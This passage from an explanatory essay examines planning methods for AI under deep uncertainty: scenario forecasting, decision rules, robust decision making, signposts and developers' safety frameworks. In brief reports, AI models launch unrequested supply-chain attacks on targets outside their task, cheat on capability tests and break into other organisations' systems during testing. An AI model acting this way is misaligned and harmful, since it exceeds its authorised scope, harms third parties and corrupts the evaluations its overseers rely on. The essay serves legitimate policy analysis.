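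Sarma and colleagues want something similar for AGI. They would also ask conditional questions, because a probability alone doesn't show what a decision would change. For example, they would ask how fast AI would advance if governments invested more or reached a diplomatic agreement. In their experience, this kind of planning rarely happens unless senior officials insist on it.

Here is how the method might work for a labour ministry that is deciding whether to expand unemployment benefits, a change that would take several years of legislation and administration. GO-Science's scenarios overlap (it expects the real future to include elements of all five), so their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%. The ministry needs outcomes that don't overlap, and it chooses three for the end of 2030:

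- **Plateau:** AI still can't do most office tasks without close supervision.
- **Assistance:** AI can do most office tasks, but office employment has fallen by less than 10%.
- **Displacement:** AI can do most office tasks, and office employment has fallen by 10% or more.

It starts by giving the three outcomes probabilities of 30%, 45% and 25%. It then writes three questions that will have answers by the end of 2027, and estimates how likely a "yes" to each question would be if events were heading toward each outcome. All the figures are invented.

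| Question | Plateau | Assistance | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI system set a new record on a leading mathematics test? | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Will an AI system complete a month-long software project unaided? | 20% | 70% | 75% |
| Will adverts for junior office jobs fall at least 20% further than other job adverts? | 5% | 15% | 50% |

The question about mathematics is nearly useless, because a record is likely in every case. The software question would show whether AI had reached a plateau, but it hardly separates assistance from displacement, the distinction that matters for benefits. The question about job adverts does separate them. The ministry's figures imply a 21% chance of a "yes" (0.30 × 5% + 0.45 × 15% + 0.25 × 50%). By Bayes' rule, a "yes" would raise the probability of displacement from 25% to 60%, and a "no" would lower it to 16%.

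The ministry can also act before the answer arrives. Suppose that by mid-2027 its forecasters, who started near 21%, give a 40% chance of a "yes". The probability of displacement is then 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 16%, or about 34%, which may be enough to start drafting the legislation. If the forecasters had said 40% before any news, the ministry should have suspected that its starting probabilities or its table were wrong.

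Some combinations of answers would suggest that the ministry had left out a scenario. For example, its figures imply about a 6% chance that no AI system can complete the software project but adverts for junior office jobs collapse anyway, assuming the two answers are independent within each outcome. If that happened, employers might be cutting jobs because of what they expect AI to do, which none of the three outcomes describes.

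The method's weak point is the table, because only one of the three futures will happen and nobody can score the estimates for the other two. The method still depends on an unverifiable judgement about 2030, but it divides that judgement into smaller parts that people can debate separately. Forecasters may also be slow to see a scenario approaching, since they have repeatedly underestimated AI's benchmark scores.

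The best evidence for combining scenarios with probabilities concerns the choice of questions. In 2024 Tegan McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk from AI. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would shift their probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. By their estimates, the interview questions that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. But this measures how much eight people expected to learn, which doesn't show that their forecasts would become more accurate.

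No published experiment appears to have compared plans made with the combined method to plans made from scenarios or forecasts alone. Researchers could run one modeled on the freight workshops. Every group would get the same scenarios, and a randomly chosen half of the groups would also get regular forecasts on a cluster of questions. The researchers would then compare how early each half changed its plans and how often it did so for no good reason.

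## Choosing a policy that holds up across several futures

A ministry that has worked out several possible futures for AI still has to choose a policy before it knows which one will happen. If it trusts the probabilities it gives each future, it can pick the policy with the best average result. Decision theorists have proposed other rules for people who have no probabilities or can't agree on them, and researchers at RAND have developed a method for finding policies that do reasonably well in many futures.

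### Four rules and one table

Suppose a government is deciding how much capacity, such as trained staff, computing power and legal powers, to build for AI emergencies. It could spend almost nothing until the danger is clearer, start a crash programme, or set up a small unit now and enlarge it in stages. The table shows each policy's score in four futures like the OECD's. The scores are invented, in arbitrary units, and already account for each policy's cost.

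| Policy | AI stalls | AI slows | AI continues | AI accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Crash preparation | 30 | 45 | 70 | 80 |
| Staged capacity | 75 | 70 | 60 | 50 |

The expected value of a policy is its average score, weighted by the probability of each future. If all four futures are equally likely, waiting has an expected value of 47.5, crash preparation 56.25 and staged capacity 63.75. Crash preparation overtakes staged capacity if the chance of acceleration exceeds 40%, and waiting becomes the best policy if the chance of a stall exceeds 64%, assuming in each case that the other three futures are equally likely.

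Maximin, a rule associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, selects the policy with the highest worst score and needs no probabilities. Here it selects staged capacity, whose worst score is 50, against 30 and 0 for the others. The rule is so cautious that it would select a policy that scores 50 in every future over one that scores 49 in one future and 100 in the other three.

Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. Regret is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done. If AI stalls, the best policy scores 90 and crash preparation scores 30, so crash preparation has a regret of 60. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret across all the futures is smallest.

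| Policy | AI stalls | AI slows | AI continues | AI accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Crash preparation | 60 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Staged capacity | 15 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

Staged capacity wins again. It is never the single best policy in any future, but it is never very far behind the best one.

Satisficing, Herbert Simon's term, means choosing an option that is good enough. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, adapt it to severe uncertainty. They argue that people should decide what outcome would be good enough, then choose the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances. This rule is reasonable only if the threshold is. If 50 is good enough, staged capacity succeeds in all four futures and each of the other policies succeeds in two. If the government insists on 70, each of the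 three policies succeeds in two futures, and if it insists on 80, staged capacity succeeds in none.

### How an extra option can change the choice

Minimax regret has a well-known defect. Suppose an official adds a fourth policy, spending the whole budget on a defence system that works only against extremely advanced AI. This policy scores 0 in the first three futures and 150 if AI accelerates.

The best score under acceleration is now 150 instead of 80, so each original policy's regret in that future rises by 70 points. The largest regret is now 150 for waiting, 70 for crash preparation, 100 for staged capacity and 90 for the new policy. The rule now picks crash preparation, even though the three original policies' scores haven't changed and the government doesn't want the new policy.

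The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954. It matters in practice because an official who favoured crash preparation could get it by adding a far-fetched option to the list. Expected value and maximin don't have this problem, because a new option may rank first but can't change the order of the old ones.

Supporters of the rule can reply that a new option sometimes provides information. If the government could gain 150 points when AI accelerates, then it had underestimated how much its choice mattered in that future. This reply is fair if the option is feasible, but not if someone made the option up. A government that uses the rule should agree on a list of feasible policies before anyone calculates regrets, and should look at the whole table as well as the policy the rule selects.

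### Robust decision making, step by step

Lempert and Popper trace robust decision making to their separate work at RAND in the early 1990s on climate change and on the move of eastern Europe's communist countries to market economies. They call an action robust if it promises to meet people's goals reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, whatever future arrives. The method relies heavily on computer models, but Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, stresses that the models are meant to improve decisions rather than predictions.

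Analysts begin by drawing up four lists with the people who will make the decision or be affected by it. The lists cover the possible actions, the uncertainties outside the decision-makers' control, the models that connect actions to results, and the measures for judging those results. For the government in the example, the uncertainties might include how fast AI improves, how long it takes to train staff and how much AI companies reveal. The measures might be lives lost and money spent. Analysts keep such measures separate because people disagree about how to weigh them against each other.

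The analysts then take one policy, often the one the government already favours, and run it through many futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertainties. Lempert describes running a model thousands to millions of times to do this.

The next step, scenario discovery, is to search for simple conditions that describe the futures in which the policy fails. Suppose staged capacity fails in 1,500 of 10,000 futures. Using a search algorithm, analysts find that in most of these failures, AI's abilities double in less than four months and training staff takes more than a year. Both conditions hold in 1,600 futures, and the policy fails in 1,200 of them. The conditions therefore have a coverage of 80%, the share of all failures they capture (1,200 of 1,500), and a density of 75%, the share of the futures they describe that are failures (1,200 of 1,600). Looser conditions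 would usually raise coverage and lower density, and adding a third or fourth condition would make the description harder for officials to use.

Scenario discovery reverses the usual order of scenario planning. GO-Science wrote its scenarios first and left departments to test policies against them. In scenario discovery, analysts start with a policy and test it to find the scenarios in which it fails. "Fast progress and slow training" matters to this government because its plan fails in that scenario.

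Once the officials know how the policy fails, they can amend it. Suppose they sign contracts that let them borrow trained staff from companies and universities at short notice. The contracts lower the score by 5 points in every future but add 20 if AI accelerates, so the scores become 70, 65, 55 and 65. The largest regret falls from 30 to 20, and the worst score rises from 50 to 55. The analysts then run the amended policy through the futures again, look for new weaknesses and repeat the process.

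Finally, they show the trade-offs. If the other three futures are equally likely, the contracts are worth signing once the chance of acceleration exceeds 25%, and crash preparation becomes the better choice only above 50%. Two officials who put that chance at 30% and 45% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should sign. Lempert calls this approach "agree on decisions". It brings in probabilities at the end, when people know which ones matter and roughly how precise they have to be.

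Popper and colleagues illustrated the process in 2006 with environmental policy for the 21st century. They used a simplified model in which growing population and wealth increase pollution, and new technology reduces it. Their starting policy included a market in pollution permits. They tested this policy in many futures, including some with sudden changes in technology or in what people value. They then identified the groups of futures in which it was vulnerable and used these to suggest improvements.

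### Water planning on the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people in the American south-west. An agreement from 1922 divides 15 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres) between two groups of states, and a later treaty entitles Mexico to another 1.5 million. In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the main dams, and the seven states that share the river began studying whether the river could meet these demands until 2060. RAND helped them apply robust decision making.

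The analysts created 23,508 futures by combining possible river flows with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules. The flows came from historical records, reconstructions of past climate and climate models. The analysts then used a model of the river and its reservoirs to simulate each future month by month.

A main goal was to keep Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. Under existing management, this goal was at risk if the river's long-run flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. In the climate projections, those conditions corresponded to at least 2°F (about 1.1°C) of warming with precipitation less than 5% above its historical average. So in a warmer climate, the lake could fall too low even if precipitation rose slightly. The river's historical record already contained such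 flow conditions, so the states couldn't dismiss the risk as remote.

The states then compared four packages of measures, such as conservation, reuse of wastewater and desalination. In futures with a declining supply, the lake was critically low least often under the package designed for reliability and the package that contained every measure. These two cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package that favoured the environment protected the lake less well, but its cost stayed between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion. The fourth package contained only the measures that the reliability and environmental packages shared. Most participants could accept it, but it could do less to prevent shortages. The states and the bureau have since gone ahead with the measures with the least regret.

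A follow-up analysis by Evan Bloom in 2015 found a pattern similar to the one in the invented table. Keeping existing management led to the most regret in dry futures, and carrying out every measure at once led to the most regret in wet ones. Policies that added measures as conditions worsened did better across the range, though they still resulted in too little building in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. Bloom also found that if a severe decline in supply was about 30% likely, probably none of the packages would be enough, and the region would need larger changes such as water markets or new pricing.

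*Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) describes the drought in the basin as unexpectedly severe and long. Lake Mead fell to about 1,040 feet in the summer of 2022. Ten years earlier, the study had identified low flows and a long drought as the main danger to the lake, which counts in the method's favour. But nobody can say how much difference the method made, because we don't know what would have happened on the Colorado River if officials had planned in the ordinary way.

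### Attempts to use the method for AI

Economists have called for robust AI policies without necessarily using this method. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) analysed how faster growth, job losses and greater inequality from AI could affect US federal debt, and concluded that policies robust to different scenarios would be especially valuable.

*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) comes closest to a full application of this approach. Sytsma built an economic model in which horizontal automation replaces people in tasks they now do and vertical automation improves processes that machines already carry out. He ran 81 packages of incentives and disincentives through thousands of futures, which differed in how fast automation spread, how much it raised productivity and how much tasks depended on one another. He then compared the packages on growth, inequality, regret and the share of futures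 in which they reached a given target.

The best packages all included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the objective. Whether to encourage horizontal automation as well depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads by itself. For a government that wants to keep growth at its historical rate and limit inequality, Sytsma suggests strong support for vertical automation and moderate limits on horizontal automation. Several packages could produce moderate growth, but growth fast enough to change which country leads the world economy required much more specific policies and technological conditions.

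Sytsma's work covers growth and inequality. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply the same principles to extreme risks, using ratings instead of a simulation. They collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. They also listed 65 capabilities a government might need, such as the ability to shut down a deployed model. For each capability in each scenario, a rater judges whether it would help, whether a government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how effective it would be and what harm it might do to others.

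A government can then apply different decision rules to the same ratings. One rule, which Mengesha and colleagues call "no-regret", is to count the scenarios in which a capability is at least moderately effective and has no severe side effects. This is looser than zero regret in Savage's sense, since another capability might have done better. A stricter rule is to count only the scenarios in which the capability would change the course of the crisis.

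Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked first or near the top under most of the rules. If that result held up, a government could start on both before deciding how much risk to accept. The exception was the strict rule, which mobilising institutions met in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system met it in 32%. Coordination helped in many crises but was seldom decisive, whereas containment was decisive in some.

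The results are preliminary. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. Mengesha and colleagues say the particular ranking is tentative and present the work as a demonstration of the method. The work also leaves out repeatedly revising a plan, which is a large part of robust decision making.

A 2026 proposal on an AI safety forum goes further. It calls for open-source software that would generate tens of thousands of futures, so that think tanks could test their AI policies and find the clusters of futures in which those policies fail. It recommends giving the futures much more practical detail than most AI scenarios contain. After a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, for example, the right policy might depend on whether the chip factories survive, whether the United States has stockpiled chips and whether the Dutch government will restrict exports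 of chip-making machines. The proposal's author had not seen any computational work of this kind on AI governance, and seems to have overlooked Sytsma's report from the year before. Still, nobody seems to have published a study that takes an AI safety policy through all the steps.

### Who chooses the futures

The result of a robustness analysis can depend on which futures the analysts include. If the government in the example leaves out the future in which AI stalls, crash preparation's largest regret falls from 60 to 25, while staged capacity's stays at 30. Using minimax regret, the government would then choose crash preparation. Britain's health department also left out futures when it kept only the three scenarios with more capable AI, so a policy that looked robust in its exercise might not have looked robust across all five.

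Real preparedness plans have had this problem. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios the United States once used for national emergency planning were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities the government thought it needed. In Britain, pandemic influenza topped the risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations didn't account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

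Counting the futures in which a policy succeeds has a further problem, because the result depends on how the analyst divides them. Suppose a score of 60 is good enough. Staged capacity then succeeds in three of the four futures and crash preparation in two. If an analyst splits "AI accelerates" into three variants with the same scores, staged capacity succeeds in three of six futures and crash preparation in four. Crash preparation now succeeds more often, even though nothing about the world has changed. Minimax regret avoids this problem because duplicates don't alter the largest regret.

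Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, raise a deeper form of this worry. They ask whether robust satisficing seems sensible only because people tacitly use probabilities, which deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. Sytsma, for example, describes his measure of robustness as the probability of reaching the desired outcome across scenarios, but the share of simulated futures in which a policy succeeds is a probability only if each future is equally likely. Anyone who prefers a policy because it succeeds in 80% of runs is giving the runs roughly equal weight, even if unintentionally.

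Some defenders accept part of this criticism. Mengesha and colleagues concede that without explicit weights, "library composition becomes the implicit weighting". To make the choice visible, they fixed three yes-or-no features for each class of crisis in advance, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario for every combination. But when more than one scenario fitted a combination, they chose the more severe one, and their collection resembles GO-Science's Take-Off more than its Slow Burn. The forum post *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* defends a similar approach against the charge that choosing scenarios is arbitrary. Its author agrees that it would be a mistake to concentrate on wildly unrealistic worst cases, but replies that the field has methods for finding relevant scenarios, though they still require judgement.

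Scenario discovery offers a better reply than either of these. The share of runs in which a policy succeeds depends on how many futures with fast progress and slow training the analysts simulated. The finding that the policy fails in those futures doesn't depend much on that number, provided they simulated enough to find the pattern. Officials should therefore give more weight to the conditions in which a policy fails than to its success rate, and then judge for themselves how likely those conditions are.

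Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for a "good enough" policy (satisficing) instead of looking for the best one, with robustness counted among its merits. If the threshold is 50, a policy that scores 51 in every future passes, and so does one that scores 90 in every future. Taken literally, the rule gives no reason to prefer the second. They consider arguments for satisficing from decision theory and voting theory, and use them to choose among versions of the rule.

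*Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* discusses whether robust decision making is supposed to define the right choice at all. It describes how analysts studying flood defences might use early results to think of wall designs that nobody had considered, and to revise the set of futures. If the method is mainly a way of finding better options, the defects of any one decision rule matter less. In the worked example, the contracts for borrowed staff improved staged capacity under both maximin and minimax regret, and the officials would not have thought of them without looking at how the plan failed.

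### Planning with models that nobody trusts

The Colorado study used a model of the river that its users had relied on for years. The physics of water flow is well understood, and engineers know how much each reservoir holds. No comparable model exists for how AI research speeds itself up, how a deceptive AI system would behave or how governments would react. A critic can reasonably object that the result of running a bad model 20,000 times is still a guess, even if it looks more impressive.

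Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, replies that this objection applies more strongly to using models for prediction, which requires the model to be right. Prediction fails just when planners need it most, because the system is complex and people disagree about what the data mean. Adding detail to fix a predictive model can also make it so complicated that few people can criticise its assumptions. Planners who explore with a model instead ask only what would follow if certain assumptions were true. Even a weak model can show that a plan depends on having two years' warning, and officials can then consider whether they are likely to get it.

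Planners can also use several models, which Lempert calls model pluralism. In climate policy, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) combines rival versions of the components of economic models of climate change. It averages over uncertain numbers within each combination but doesn't assign probabilities to the combinations, because experts disagree about which is right. It then looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all the combinations, which favours faster cuts in emissions. An analyst could treat the rival models of AI progress the same way.

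These replies are only partly convincing. They work best where the models differ in their numbers and the planner can include the whole range, and less well where every model leaves out the same thing, because a policy can then look robust in all of them and still fail. Sytsma's main result held across thousands of futures, but they all came from one model of the economy, and different incentives might do better in a different model. The 2026 forum proposal acknowledges a related danger, which is that if many think tanks adapted the same base model, they would tend to make the same mistakes, whereas today their errors are at least somewhat independent.

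Expert ratings avoid the need for a simulation, but they rely on the experts' own understanding of how a policy would work. Mengesha and colleagues concede that where a government has never done something, any rating of how well it would work is an informed guess. Analysts could build usable models now for the parts of AI policy that resemble familiar problems, such as unemployment benefits or the supply of electricity to data centres. For loss of control over AI, the early steps of the method are probably more useful at present than a large simulation. In those steps, people state their assumptions and look for the ones that must hold for their plan to work.

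### Regret and impact

Ord's list of 14 mistakes includes choosing a plan that minimises regret instead of one that maximises impact. His example is people who avoid long projects because they would feel like a "chump" if they spent years on one and AI then made it obsolete. He accepts that the chance of early AI might reduce the expected value of a five-year project by 20% or even 50%. But if the project would otherwise achieve ten times as much as a shorter one, it is still much better.

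The regret Ord describes is a feeling, and it is uneven because people can easily picture having wasted five years but rarely picture the good they failed to do by choosing something small. Savage's minimax regret rule counts both losses. Suppose a short project achieves 10 whatever happens, while a long one achieves 100 if AI comes late and nothing if it comes early. The largest regret is 10 for the long project and 90 for the short one. Minimax regret therefore selects the long project, which Ord also recommends, while maximin would select the short one.

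Minimax regret conflicts with Ord's advice when a planner has probabilities worth using. Suppose the government in the worked example puts the chance of acceleration at 60%, with the other three futures equally likely. Crash preparation then has an expected value of about 67, and staged capacity about 57. Minimax regret still recommends staged capacity, and would even if the chance of acceleration were 99%. Ord is right that a planner shouldn't follow the rule in such a case.

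In robust decision making, regret is one of several things analysts show decision-makers, along with costs and the conditions in which each policy fails. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the method as deliberation supported by analysis, which helps the people involved learn and reach agreement. A government that is confident of acceleration can use the same results to choose crash preparation. A government whose advisers put the chance of acceleration anywhere from 10% to 60% has no single expected value to maximise, so a small maximum regret is a good reason for it to choose a policy.

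Ord's advice to governments is close to what a robust analysis would probably recommend. He wants them to hedge against early AI while also building treaties and institutions that may take many years. The mayor in his volcano comparison would plan the evacuation but also start on earthworks to divert the lava, in case the eruption comes years later. Ord differs from defenders of robust decision making mainly over what to do when the odds clearly favour one course. He would take the course with the highest expected impact, whereas someone strictly following minimax regret would give up some of that impact to avoid falling far short in a less likely future.

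## Plans that change when stated warning signs appear

Staged capacity did well in the invented emergency example, but a government using it must still decide what will start each stage. If nobody settles that in advance, officials will argue about it while AI advances, and anyone who opposes the spending can keep asking for more evidence. Two planning methods address this by attaching warning signs to a plan and preparing the next step early.

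### Assumptions and signposts

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a method they developed at RAND for the US Army. Military planners had been extrapolating trends to a most likely future, and then the Soviet Union collapsed. The method starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

1. List the plan's important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force significant changes to it.
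2. Find the assumptions that plausible events could break within the planning period.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate that an assumption is becoming more or less secure.
4. Choose shaping actions, which try to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be better.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption to fail anyway.

For the second step, the researchers told 16 experts to imagine waking up after sleeping for 30 years. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before saying what the Army's purpose should now be. The questions showed which changes the experts thought would matter, without anyone having to predict them.

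The health ministry deciding how many radiologists to train could use the same steps. Suppose its plan assumes that in 2040 a doctor will still have to check every scan. One signpost is the share of scans that software reports without a doctor's check. The ministry can set a trigger, a value at which it takes a stated action. For example, it could cut the next intake of trainees by a quarter when the share reaches 5%. As a hedge, it could keep the first few years of training broad so that trainees can move to another speciality.

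A signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues found the first condition harder to meet. The Army assumed, for example, that the United States would remain the world's policeman, but no single United Nations peacekeeping mission would show that this had changed. Shell found a clearer signpost when it was considering a huge gas platform in the North Atlantic. The platform would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high, and they could fall if western Europe dropped an informal limit on Soviet gas. Shell's planners thought this would require a political thaw in Moscow, so they identified the people likely to lead one, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. This account comes from Peter Schwartz, who had worked on Shell's scenarios, and insiders tend to retell the signposts that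 worked.

Little other evidence shows that the method improves plans. Dewar and colleagues concede that even following one plan for years proves nothing without a rival plan to compare it with. They judge the method by whether planners find it useful, which is a weak test.

### The Thames flood plan

Assumption-based planning repairs one plan, while adaptive pathways map several possible sequences of actions. Marjolijn Haasnoot and other researchers set out this approach in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). For each action, planners first identify the conditions under which it would stop working, then estimate when those conditions might arrive. One flood wall might cope with a metre of sea-level rise and a higher one with two. A new climate forecast changes the estimated dates but not those limits. Planners then work out which actions can follow which, and avoid early steps that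 would rule out useful later ones.

London's flood defences are the best-known example. After the floods of 1953, engineers took 30 years to plan and build the Thames Barrier and the defences around it, according to *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008). The barrier closes against dangerous tides, and it will have to close more often as the sea rises. The limit is an average of 50 closures a year, according to Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, because engineers need the rest of the time for maintenance. The Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, plans to raise the defences upstream before closures exceed that limit, so that it can let higher tides through.

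The Environment Agency published its Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The table is based on the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Raise defences downstream | By 2040, after 5 years of planning | By 2040, after 10–15 years of planning |
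| Decide how to upgrade or replace the barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |

The upstream deadline moved because newer climate data and a better model of the tides showed that closures would become more frequent sooner. The downstream deadline didn't move, but the latest date to start planning went from 2035 to between 2025 and 2030 because the agency had underestimated how long planning takes. The upgraded or new barrier has to be working by 2070, so a decision in 2040 leaves 30 years, about as long as the first barrier took. The agency is keeping every option open because the options now look much closer in costs and benefits than they did in 2012.

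AI planners can copy this structure but would need more frequent checks. The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. That is reasonable for sea level, but a measure that doubles every four months would grow about 33,000-fold between two five-year checks. Nobody knows yet whether a government will pay for the barrier, the plan's most expensive decision, when the date comes.

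### Enough warning to act

A trigger helps only if the warning it gives is longer than the time people need to notice it, decide what to do and do it. If a measure doubles every *d* months and the whole response takes *L* months, the response must start when the measure stands at

dangerous level × 2^(−*L*/*d*).

| Time needed to respond | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 12 months |
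|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1/2.8 of the dangerous level | 1/1.8 | 1/1.4 |
| 18 months | 1/23 | 1/6 | 1/2.8 |
| 36 months | 1/512 | 1/35 | 1/8 |

Suppose a government thinks the danger begins when AI can complete month-long software tasks, about 160 working hours, and that it needs 18 months to respond. In 2026 both Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute put the doubling time of METR's time horizon near four months. At that rate, the government should act when the horizon reaches about 7 hours. METR's estimate had already reached 12 hours by February 2026, so this government would be late. With a seven-month doubling time, it could have waited until 27 hours. A trigger at such a small fraction of the dangerous level will look far too early to most people, so it will be hard to defend politically.

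The government can also shorten its response time. If it drafts the legislation and signs the staffing contracts now, it will need only 6 months to respond, and the trigger rises from 7 hours to 57.

Infrequent monitoring also shortens the warning time. A measure that doubles every four months can grow eightfold between annual checks. Counting disasters gives even poorer warning, because they are too rare to show a trend until late. The Thames planners track barrier closures, which happen every year. For AI, near misses and test results would serve the same purpose.

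### RAND's two triggers

Sarma and colleagues treat two developments as triggers for governments to reassess their plans. The first is AI completing multiweek software projects unaided, and the second is the automation of more than half of AI research. They also treat these as the two signs that longer timelines need revising.

The evidence available in late 2026 doesn't show that AI has reached the first warning sign. A two-week project takes about 80 working hours. In May, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at a 50% success rate. In September, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's agents had needed human intervention on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

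Whether AI has reached the second trigger depends on what is counted. Anthropic said that Claude, its AI model, wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May. It also said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. METR's November estimate suggests a third figure, 40%. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its historical rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI contributes 0.8 of every 2 units of progress. A ministry that had set the trigger at "over half" without specifying half of what could claim that it was met in May or that it still hasn't been. Even Anthropic's 26% figure would pass 50% early in 2027 if it rose another 25 points in six months.

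Sarma and colleagues warn against treating their indicators as trip wires that automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional exams and reached the top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, and no single result changed policy much. They think thresholds are hard to specify, that people dispute the significance of a threshold when it is reached, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They would use indicators to structure regular assessments, without committing to particular responses.

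If policy didn't change when AI crossed earlier thresholds, one likely reason is that nobody had decided beforehand what to do at that point. A government can't sensibly settle its whole response years ahead, but it can commit to who will meet within two weeks of a trigger, what money they can release, and what happens by default if they don't agree.

Different policies also need different warning signs. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what a model can do in tests, because a model that helps design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. Help for displaced workers can wait until job losses are observed, provided the government has already built the systems to deliver it.

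### A signpost that reached its limit

METR's time horizon has many of the qualities of a good signpost. It comes from an organisation outside the AI companies, it has a long record and non-specialists can understand it. But in May METR said that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The government that prepared so that it could wait until 57 hours would therefore be waiting for a value that the test can't reliably measure.

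METR's time-horizon estimate for one 2026 model ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated. At four months per doubling, that gap equals about 18 months of progress. A government that needs 18 months to respond could therefore lose all its warning time because of the choice of scoring rule. Dewar and colleagues worried about signposts that an opponent could fake, such as false messages from an enemy army, and a model that exploits flaws in a test creates a similar problem.

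The timing condition also applies to the tests. If a harder set of tasks takes a year to build, and the time horizon doubles every four months, planners should start building it when models reach an eighth of the old test's limit. For a 16-hour limit, that is two hours, which models passed in 2025. Until a better test exists, planners could add a signpost that doesn't depend on task length, such as how often engineers have to intervene when an agent is doing real work.

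### Developers' safety frameworks

Several AI companies have published plans of this kind for their own models. These safety frameworks name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company will apply once a model has them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. For cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

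OpenAI first treated a release as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical. Two days later it began giving selected customers a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

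The framework affected OpenAI's actions, and the August pause came before the company was certain. But only seven months separated High from Critical, so work on any safeguard that took longer to build had to begin before the first warning. OpenAI also ran the process itself, from deciding that the model had crossed the threshold to deciding that its safeguards were good enough for release. On 28 September, Britain's AI Security Institute reported tests of a pre-release Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task. The tests show how much depends on the safeguards working, but they don't show that the released version would do the same.

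Anthropic's earlier policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

A serious argument for the change is that if one company stops and its rivals don't, the frontier passes to developers who may be less careful. The pledge seems to have rested on the assumption that a lone pause would make the world safer. Dewar's later book *Assumption-Based Planning* uses the term "load-bearing" for such an assumption, and a company that stops believing it has reason to change its plan. But competition was also the most predictable pressure on the pledge. A promise to stop matters most when a company has strong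 reasons to continue, and outsiders who relied on this one lost it before Anthropic had ever stopped because of it.

The Environment Agency also revises its plan, so the power to revise isn't the whole problem. Its main changes were based on published evidence about tides and planning times, and they moved action earlier. A developer could make its framework more credible by letting stricter rules take effect at once but delaying looser ones for a year. That delay would have kept Anthropic's pledge in force through all of 2026. The developer could also have an outside body judge whether a model has crossed a threshold.

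Both companies did pause some work later that year without such a rule. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, and OpenAI stopped some training and shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies may therefore pause without a pledge that requires it. But both paused after their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, whereas a trigger is supposed to prompt action before the harm occurs.

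### False alarms, missed warnings and waiting

An early trigger produces more false alarms than a late one but misses fewer real dangers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous capability is coming. An early trigger fires in 90% of the cases where it is coming and 20% of the cases where it isn't. A late trigger fires in 60% and 5% of those cases, respectively. The response costs 1 unit and prevents the harm if it starts on time.

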